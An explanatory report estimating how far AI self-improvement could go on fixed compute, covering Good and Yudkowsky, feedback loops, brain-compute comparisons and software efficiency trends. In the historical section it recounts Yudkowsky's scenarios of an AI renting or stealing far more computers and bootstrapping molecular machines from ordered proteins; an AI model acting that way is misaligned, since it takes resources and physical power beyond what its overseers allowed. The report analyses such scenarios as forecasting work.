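# How far AI self-improvement could go before it runs out of compute, and whether nanotechnology could supply more

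## The question, where it came from and how it is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system does the research that makes AI systems better, so that each improvement helps produce the next. Much of that research yields software, such as a better learning algorithm or a way to get the same answer with less computation. Software costs little to copy and needs no new factory, so a system that found such improvements by itself might become far more capable on the computers its developer already owns. Those computers would eventually set a limit, because they can perform only so many operations per second and every useful program needs some of them.

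The question has two parts. The first is how much capability an AI system could gain on existing computers from improvements that take little compute. The second is whether, once those improvements run out, nanotechnology could let the process continue by turning raw matter and energy into more computers. Nanotechnology here means atomically precise manufacturing, which is making objects by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. Its appeal here is the possibility of a replicator, a machine or set of machines that can make a complete copy of itself from supplied materials and energy. Nobody has built one, but a population of replicators that doubled every day would grow about a thousandfold in ten days, and if it also made computers, the supply of computers could grow at a similar pace.

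### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of AI self-improvement dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even after machines have taken over the research, each improvement could be harder than the one before, and this or a bottleneck elsewhere could slow progress enough to prevent an explosion.

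In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared a system improved by constant effort with one that improves itself. In the first case, a constant effort m gives the system ability y = mt after time t, a straight line. In the second, the rate of growth is proportional to ability, dy/dt = my, so ability grows like compound interest, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall quickly or to accelerate rapidly, though he did not claim that it would follow this exact curve. He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to be balanced finely enough to give a gentle rise at human pace.

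A reader replied under the post that m can take any value. The equation does allow this, and ability doubles every twenty years if m is 0.035 per year and every month if m is 8.3 per year. Yudkowsky's case rested more on other evidence, such as how quickly human brains had evolved past those of chimpanzees, and on sudden gains in hardware. He imagined an AI that improves itself too slowly to matter until it rents, or steals, access to far more computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, he wrote, that would still be quite a speedup. He acknowledged in a parenthesis that physics will limit what finite hardware can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in finite time, but argued that his forecast would still hold if both limits lie very far above the human brain. Those limits correspond to the two halves of the question, and Yudkowsky did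 not put a number on either.

Nanotechnology entered the discussion as the way past the first limit. In the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how a mind that can only think and send messages could act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology. In the scenario in his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI first makes the gains that need no new chip factories, by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing machines. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machines, starting with proteins ordered from laboratories, and it begins to build much faster processors.

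The 2013 paper also named the missing step in Good's argument "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and used the first nuclear reactor to explain it. In a reactor, k is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes (strictly, engineers count the neutrons). The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Enrico Fermi's pile at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether a feedback loop grows, but its speed also depends on the delay in each cycle.

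Yudkowsky sketched one future for k below 1, in which added computing power yields less and less, one for k slightly above 1, and one for k far above 1. He attributed the middle case, a general economic speed-up in which no single AI matters much, to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the matter online in late 2008. Yudkowsky doubted that year that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, but by 2013 he was asking every side to write down its curve of returns so that evidence could rule out some of the curves.

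### What deep learning changed

When Yudkowsky began writing about AI self-improvement, nobody had an AI method that worked well. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) recall that his best guess was a "seed AI", a small, clean program built by people who understood intelligence, which would then take over improving itself. Such a program would improve itself by editing its own source code.

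The source code of a modern deep learning system is fairly short and describes a network and a procedure for adjusting it. Nearly everything the system can do depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the procedure sets, and neither the developers nor the system itself can interpret most of them. To produce a better version of itself, a model has to write a better training procedure or produce better data, rather than correct bad lines in a file, and somebody then has to pay for the training. In 2008, a reader of *Hard Takeoff* guessed that an AI's mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, so it might build a better successor and yet be unable to change itself much. Another reader answered that the difference hardly matters, since an AI that can write a better AI has closed the self-improvement loop either way.

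The second reader seems right about the loop, and the first about the compute and time it needs. Soares and Bensinger hold that the core of the argument still applies to deep learning, and they have a point about the logic, though a commenter disputed their history because MIRI's predecessor had meant to build a seed AI itself. But each full turn of the loop now takes a training run, which uses a known number of chips for a known time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. Adjusting a finished model takes less compute and much less time. This reliance on training runs makes self-improvement easier to measure than it was in 2008, and makes it harder to picture an AI improving itself overnight by thought alone.

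### The units

Training sets the weights. The computer repeatedly gives the network examples or tasks, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, computes an output from an input without changing the weights. Both consist almost entirely of arithmetic, so they share a unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

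Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, six OOMs are a factor of a million, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, relative to a fixed reference year. If a developer has twice the chips it had in the reference year, and its software gets three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6, or 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 orders of magnitude (OOMs). GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a real example of software gains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.8 OOMs.

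The measure is convenient but somewhat imprecise. Better software can reduce the compute needed to train a model or to run it, and these gains have different effects. If running a model takes a tenth of the compute, the developer can run ten times as many copies. The same reduction in training compute lets the developer train a more capable model on the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra copies that would be equivalent to. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) admit in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that they do not know how to weigh the two gains against each other. Some improvements also help only at large scale, so a factor like 700 may not hold for a different amount of compute.

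The most common mistake at this step is to count hardware improvements twice. The price of an answer of a given quality has fallen very fast, partly because chips have improved. An estimate will be too high if the whole fall is attributed to software and then multiplied by the growth in chip performance. Readers can spot this mistake by checking whether the software factor was calculated from dollar prices without a correction for cheaper hardware.

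### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which are used to build better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design and research work of firms such as NVIDIA (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them), so each chip performs more operations. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories and the mines that supply them, so the number of chips grows.

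| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each turn | Forethought's chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | about 65% |
| Chip production | All labour, including physical labour, in building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | about 80% |

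A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought calls the percentages very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The loops further down the table are more likely to accelerate, but their delays are longer. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, so chip production needs only a little technical progress as well to accelerate, whereas software research has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

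Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies hold the data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production has to wait for advanced robots. Earlier loops would keep running as later ones start, and each could improve only so far before reaching physical limits (roughly 12 orders of magnitude for software, on Forethought's figures, and 5 for chip production on Earth). Replicators belong in the third loop. They would matter because, if machines could copy themselves in days, the number of computers might grow without waiting years for each new factory.

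### How much of the research AI already does

The laboratories say the first loop has begun, and Chan and colleagues collect their figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google give descriptions instead of percentages. OpenAI says AI assists in practically all parts of the company, and agents that execute code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says AI plays some part in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, though how much varies by task.

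The companies reported all of these figures and descriptions themselves and have commercial reasons to look advanced. Chan and colleagues are not wholly independent either, since they include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The reported results do include failures. GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. In Der Spiegel (2026), a sceptic named Yang objects that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and must check the result line by line.

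The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose that writing code took up a quarter of a researcher's time and AI reduced that quarter to nothing. The researcher would finish the same work in three quarters of the time, a speed-up of only a third, even though AI wrote all of the code. AI writing 80% of code would make research five times faster only if researchers spent all their time writing code. Cunningham and colleagues looked instead at how much more productive AI makes research engineers. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback loops are still too weak for progress to accelerate without more people or more computers, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

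### What "intelligence explosion" means

Writers use "intelligence explosion" in two ways. For Chan and colleagues, it is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, following a usage in economics, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Growth of this second kind is easy to produce on paper. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number of doublings takes 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. No real computer can do this, because hardware has a top speed and some problems must be solved in sequence.

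This report uses the first meaning, which leaves open how far the process goes. An explosion in this sense could start quickly and then stop after, say, three orders of magnitude. Confusing the two meanings leads to bad arguments in both directions. A proof that infinite growth is impossible does not rule out ten years of progress in one year. We also learn little about where a real process would stop from a model whose curve goes to infinity.

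The estimate starts with what a given amount of compute can do, then considers how much more efficient software could become, how quickly, and whether a shortage of compute or data would end the process early. Next comes hardware, first from ordinary industry and then from atomically precise manufacturing. For the latter, the estimate considers whether it is possible, how an AI could build the first machines, and how much matter and energy could become computers. Every step uses the same example, an imagined AI developer with a single data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each step adds a row to this developer's table. Later rows build on earlier ones, so a software estimate that is one OOM too high makes the final effective compute ten times too high.

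## Working out what a given amount of compute buys

The imagined developer's data centre draws one gigawatt, about as much as the largest real ones now draw. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. A gigawatt is 10^9 joules per second. If the developer's chips perform 10^13 FLOP per joule, a convenient round figure, the data centre would provide 10^9 × 10^13 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

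That is a peak rate, and most real work runs about ten times slower. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips that draws roughly 120 kilowatts. By NVIDIA's specifications, it can perform about 6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule when it stores each number in four bits, half as many with eight bits and a quarter as many with sixteen. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is often enough for running a finished model, but training usually needs more precision. If the developer uses eight-bit numbers and a fifth of its gigawatt goes to cooling and power conversion, it can power about 480,000 of these chips, with a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

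Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported using 38 to 43% of its chips' peak rate when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. At 40%, the developer has about 10^21 useful FLOP/s. Estimates that skip these corrections usually quote a chip's speed without naming the number format. Manufacturers also sometimes double the advertised speed again by assuming that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip.

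### Comparing the data centre with a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. One of its methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between those cells, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^15 to 10^16, which comes partly from simulations of small pieces of brain and from comparing speech recognition programs with the part of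 the brain that handles hearing.

Dividing 10^21 by 10^15 gives the developer a million brain equivalents, or ten million at the rounded peak rate. Using Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 widens the estimate of one million to between 10,000 and 100 million. If the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, the data centre would match only one brain.

The same figure gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up and learns a profession. The data centre could do that much arithmetic in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Nobody can train an adult-level mind that quickly, because models trained with current methods need far more compute than this to learn what they do.

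Computing power equivalent to ten million brains would not be equivalent to ten million researchers. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create. The count also ignores what a brain has learned, so an infant's brain gets about the same figure as a physicist's. But the count could also understate the number of researchers, since a brain uses a lot of its capacity for seeing and moving, which an AI that only does research on a computer could mostly do without.

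AI workers have one large advantage over human researchers, who must each learn the profession separately. A developer trains a model only once, however many copies it runs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, that a copy includes the system's memory as well as its code, and that identical copies can share what each of them learns afterwards.

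### Counting workers by what they write

A more direct way to count AI workers is to divide the number of tokens a developer's chips can generate in a day by the number a model writes while doing a day's worth of human work. Tokens are the pieces of text, each about as long as a short word, that language models write in. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a speculative calculation for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used this kind of estimate to conclude that OpenAI had the compute to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

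Chan and colleagues apply the method to AI research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. On this basis, they claim that a single developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. The result does not independently confirm Epoch AI's, because both use the same method.

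The weak point is the second number. Models wrote half a million tokens in a working day, but they may need to write much more to do a day's research as well as a top researcher would. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If expert-level work took a hundred times as many tokens, or if each token took a hundred times as much compute, the 20 million workers would shrink to 200,000. That is still far more people than any AI company employs, so the workforce would be very large even if the estimate were off by that much. The workers would also share the chips with training runs and experiments.

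The difference between OpenAI's power use and one gigawatt is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so the imagined developer can start with the same workforce. Each of the 20 million workers would get about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure for a brain.

| The developer's starting values | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 gigawatt | fixed |
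| Peak arithmetic, rounded | 10^22 FLOP/s | depends on number format |
| Useful arithmetic | 10^21 FLOP/s | about a factor of 3 either way |
| Brain equivalents, from useful arithmetic | 1 million | 10,000 to 100 million |
| Time to perform a human lifetime's learning (10^24 FLOP) | 17 minutes | 10 seconds to 28 hours |
| Expert-level AI workers, if they cost no more to run than today's models | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |

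### More copies, faster thought and better thought

Extra compute, or software that uses compute more efficiently, can give the developer more copies of a model, faster copies, or more capable ones. How much each helps depends on the work.

More copies help when the work divides into independent parts, such as testing a thousand settings of a training method, but they help less when every copy needs the same missing idea. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Hutter wrote that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it is not obvious that intelligence keeps rising as the colony grows. He also saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

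Faster thought helps when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. A mathematician who thinks four times as fast can finish four years of such work in one year, which a thousand colleagues at normal speed could not do. Hutter separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment about a simulated society. If the computer runs the people and their surroundings twice as fast, the people notice nothing and make the same decisions. If it speeds up only the people, they have more time to think about each thing they see, which should lead to better decisions. But they also receive less new information per hour of thought, so beyond some point more thinking may add little.

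A program can be written to turn extra time into better decisions. Chess programs, for example, have always played better when they had longer to search. A well-known objection to the intelligence explosion is that a computer can add only speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Hutter makes the same observation about dogs and people. It is right about pure speed, but a dog, unlike such a program, cannot use extra time to play better chess.

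Extra computing time can improve the quality of an AI's thought very little, though. If a player has about 30 possible moves in each position, a program that checks every possibility needs 30 times the compute to see one move further ahead, and 30^4, or 810,000, times the compute to see four moves further. A millionfold increase in compute therefore adds only about four moves. Genewein and colleagues point out that such brute force fails in nearly every realistic problem. The large gains came from programs that learned which possibilities were worth examining. So the quality of an AI's thought depends heavily on its software and training, and only partly on how many operations per second it gets.

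Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough comparison between training a better model and running more copies of an existing one. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. They also estimate that one extra point helps as much as running 16 to 35% more copies. Compounded over 15 points, running the better model is equivalent to running 9 to 90 times as many copies of the old one. The range is wide because the data are poor. The calculation combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. If it is even roughly right, a developer with ten times the effective compute would often do at least as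 well by training a better model as by running ten times as many copies.

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute would allow about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking about 4 times as fast and with greater ability. Copies and speed together give 4,000 times as much thinking, which leaves a factor of 250 for ability if all three gains come from the same millionfold increase. If software can improve that much, which is a separate question, the imagined developer would go from 20 million expert-level workers to 20 billion faster and more capable ones, more than twice the number of people alive.

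The split rests mainly on Greenblatt's own judgement, since nobody has run an AI of this kind and measured what it gained. He warns at the start of his post, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that it is more speculative and confusing than his usual work. The post considers AI that already matches the best humans and improves through better algorithms. It mostly leaves aside innovations that make a model more skilled but need much more compute to run, which would mean fewer copies.

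A common mistake in such conversions is to count the same gain twice. For example, someone might assume that a millionfold rise in effective compute allows a million times as many copies, and that each copy is also faster and smarter. If the separate gains multiply to more than the total rise in compute, the estimate has this mistake.

### How far above human level

Two defined levels of ability help describe what all these workers might achieve together. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires a system to outperform, in nearly every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do it perhaps ten times faster than they could.

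Over ten years, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work. The developer's 20 million AI workers would do as much in five and a half days. They might still fail the test, because part of the experts' ten years goes on steps that must be done in order, or on waiting for results. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how to organise a large group of AI systems so that it achieves more than any human organisation. Running more copies could therefore supply the hours of work needed for superintelligence long before anyone knew how to combine the copies.

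They place an ideal agent called AIXI, invented by Hutter, above both levels. No computer can run it. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a program could express, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the best expected results. No agent can do better on average across all the tasks a computer could set, when simpler tasks count for more. Intelligence in this sense therefore has a ceiling, as does skill at noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than never losing. Nobody knows how far below this ceiling people are. Hutter doubted that humans are close to it but could not rule it out. He also thought that an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms.

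He gave no estimate of how much better the algorithms could become, so that last opinion carries limited weight. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, lists recursive improvement among four possible routes to superintelligence and leaves open whether it would explode, fade out quickly or fall somewhere in between.

### Why the gains may be narrow

A million times more effective compute might not make an AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make AI useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the software loop to continue. An AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software but stay mediocre at running a company or a biology laboratory.

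They expect something like this to come first, because AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check the result. If an AI rewrites a program to run a model with less compute, a timer shows within minutes whether it worked. Testing a new network design takes a training run, and testing a business strategy can take years. AI's achievements so far fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods for multiplying matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written so that a proof-checking program can verify them. Their list also includes AI-generated ideas for new uses of existing drugs, but those still need testing in a laboratory.

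Narrow gains can also run out quickly. Suppose that training a model has two parts that use the same amount of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other. The total falls from 2 units to 1.001, a reduction of only about half. Some parts start close to their limit. If the low-level routines for a chip's arithmetic already run at 50% of its peak rate, no AI can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the part that holds it back.

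The division between narrow and broad is cleaner in the model than in reality, as they acknowledge. A system working only to raise its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it, and either would help with almost any task. Until that happens, gains on coding and mathematics tests are weak evidence about ability at other work. Forecasters who ignore this problem tend to draw conclusions about medicine or manufacturing entirely from tests that a computer can score.

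### What more thought cannot do

Some problems would remain hard even for an AI with great and broad ability, because solving them takes more than thought. Weather forecasting is the standard example. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by 40. Thinking harder about the same measurements would not reduce the starting error. An AI could design better instruments, but someone would have to build and install them.

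Missing information sets a similar limit in less exotic cases. Suppose a thousand explanations fit the evidence equally well and every experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. It then takes about ten experiments to be sure of finding the right explanation, since ten answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 cases. A poor researcher who tested the explanations one at a time might need several hundred. Better thinking could save most of those experiments, but it couldn't reduce the number needed to be sure below about ten. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that even an ideal agent can learn only so much from a given amount of data.

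Other problems are too hard to compute even when all the necessary information is available. Perfect play in chess follows from the rules, but no existing computer can work through every possible game. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter for a computer that plays perfect chess, but probably not for one that plays perfect Go. Even so, chess programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly. Limits like these matter less in practice than they seem to, because they usually apply to the hardest cases or to perfect answers.

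Slow experiments are probably the most important limit for an AI trying to change the physical world. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each needing a month of thought and then a month in the laboratory, and each round depends on the last. People finish it in 20 months. AI workers that think four times as fast need 12.5 months, and they would still need 10 if they thought infinitely fast. To finish sooner, they would have to skip rounds by predicting the results, or find a faster laboratory method.

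How much experimental work an AI could replace with simulation varies by field. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits can't be used to determine whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Simulation can replace an experiment where scientists know the underlying laws well and the system is small enough to compute. It works poorly for whole organisms or economies. Molecular machines fall somewhere in between, and how well an AI can simulate them could determine how long the laboratory work takes.

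## Estimating how much more efficient AI software could become

The 20 million workers in the imagined data centre run on software of today's quality. If the developer can't add chips, any further gain has to come from better software, and the size of that gain depends on how far today's software is from the best that could run on the same machines. Nobody can measure this gap directly, but researchers can measure how quickly software has improved and compare how much computation machines and people need to learn. The first kind of evidence is firmer, but researchers can't tell from a rate of improvement where the improvement will stop.

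### How fast software has improved

Researchers usually express software progress as the yearly factor by which it cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year will take 3 × 10^24 next year. Cunningham and colleagues collect three main estimates, from 3 to 10. The lowest, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5 for the whole training process, including post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho's newer estimate for the whole process is 10.

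In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho estimates that AI software becomes 2 to 50 times more efficient each year. This is an 80% interval, and he admits that his answer might change from day to day. The error bars on the pretraining estimates he surveyed range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One common method picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it, and fits a line to their training compute over time. Few models qualify for each line, so the method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. The other method fits an equation to many models at once. When Ho used it, he assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill argued that this assumption, which is false, could have made progress look as much as nine times faster than it was.

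Neither method captures much of the gain from post-training, which may be large, because companies publish almost nothing about the compute it uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models also cost much more to run, which offsets part of the gain.

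A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have much the same basic design, but they came out almost six years apart, so this rate implies that efficiency rose about a millionfold between them. Epoch AI's two explanations are that the training data got better and that a few inventions became more valuable as training runs grew.

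Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public collection of text and one public training recipe (a network design and the settings for training it) for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 text came from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered by methods such as a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

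Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small network one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their extrapolation, the advantage rises by 63% a year while training compute rises 4.1-fold a year. The advantage is therefore proportional to about C^0.35, where C is training compute, so a run ten times larger makes the advantage 2.2 times larger.

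At about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023, the total efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same work, 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 for small models. The Transformer and a corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

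Some of the measured progress therefore comes from a single 2017 discovery, the Transformer, whose advantage increased each year as training budgets grew. When Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of improving models with the LSTM, efficiency rises exponentially. When they compare the same series with an ordinary Transformer, the gain is a factor of 2 and does not grow over time. A developer with fixed hardware would get none of the growth that comes from scale. The study's weak point is that its networks had at most 29 million weights. Ho calls this kind of extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

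| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | about 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole training process | 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI | Whole training process, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale, mainly design and training methods | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining with 10^19 FLOP, recipe and data together | 1.57 times |

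Patel and Han held compute constant, so the last row is in one respect the closest to the imagined developer's situation. At their rate of 1.57 times a year, software efficiency would take about five years to improve by one OOM, compared with one year at Ho's rate. But Patel and Han used tiny models and left out post-training, which has produced many of the gains of the last two years.

### Cheap improvements and their ceilings

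The easiest improvements to find are faster versions of the code that runs on the chips, since a computer can check them quickly, but they also have the smallest maximum gain. The developer's chips run at 40% of their peak on eight-bit numbers, so perfect code would make them 2.5 times as fast. Moving all the work to four-bit numbers would double the peak. Together, these changes would make the chips 5 times as fast, a gain of 0.7 OOMs, if four bits are precise enough for everything.

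AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, automates this kind of search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each new version of the code. Language models propose changes, and the best-scoring correct versions go into a database from which the next round starts. The database also keeps programs that differ from one another, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

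Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine therefore took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The result is more significant than a benchmark score because the saving occurred in the training of a leading model, but it does not show whether AI can invent a better way for models to learn. Searching for one would mean training and testing a model for every candidate, which takes much more compute than timing a routine.

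Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a much larger number. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

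This is good evidence that AI quickly became much better at a certain kind of work, but poor evidence about how much faster AI training could become. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if about 98% of the original running time was unnecessary, and a developer whose code already runs at 40% of peak doesn't have that much waste to remove. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends on the starting code and is not a real-world training speed-up. Forecasts that multiply training efficiency by 52, or extrapolate the rise from 3 to 52, don't account for how good the starting code was, which is the most common mistake with results of this kind.

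Better data, training methods and network designs change how much a model learns from each operation, so they have no such obvious cap, though they may have less obvious ones. Patel and Han got most of their data gains by selecting better text from the same crawl of the web, and they point out that this stock is finite. Careful selection may also help large models less, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

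Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. Alone, it does little to make the best model better, because somebody has to train the larger model first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the training compute, a reduction of more than thirty times.

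### Comparing AI training with a human life

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, tries to estimate the total room for improvement between the first AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers and the effective limit of software. At that limit, no change to algorithms or data could improve results on given hardware. The paper uses human learning as a marker between that first AI and the limit.

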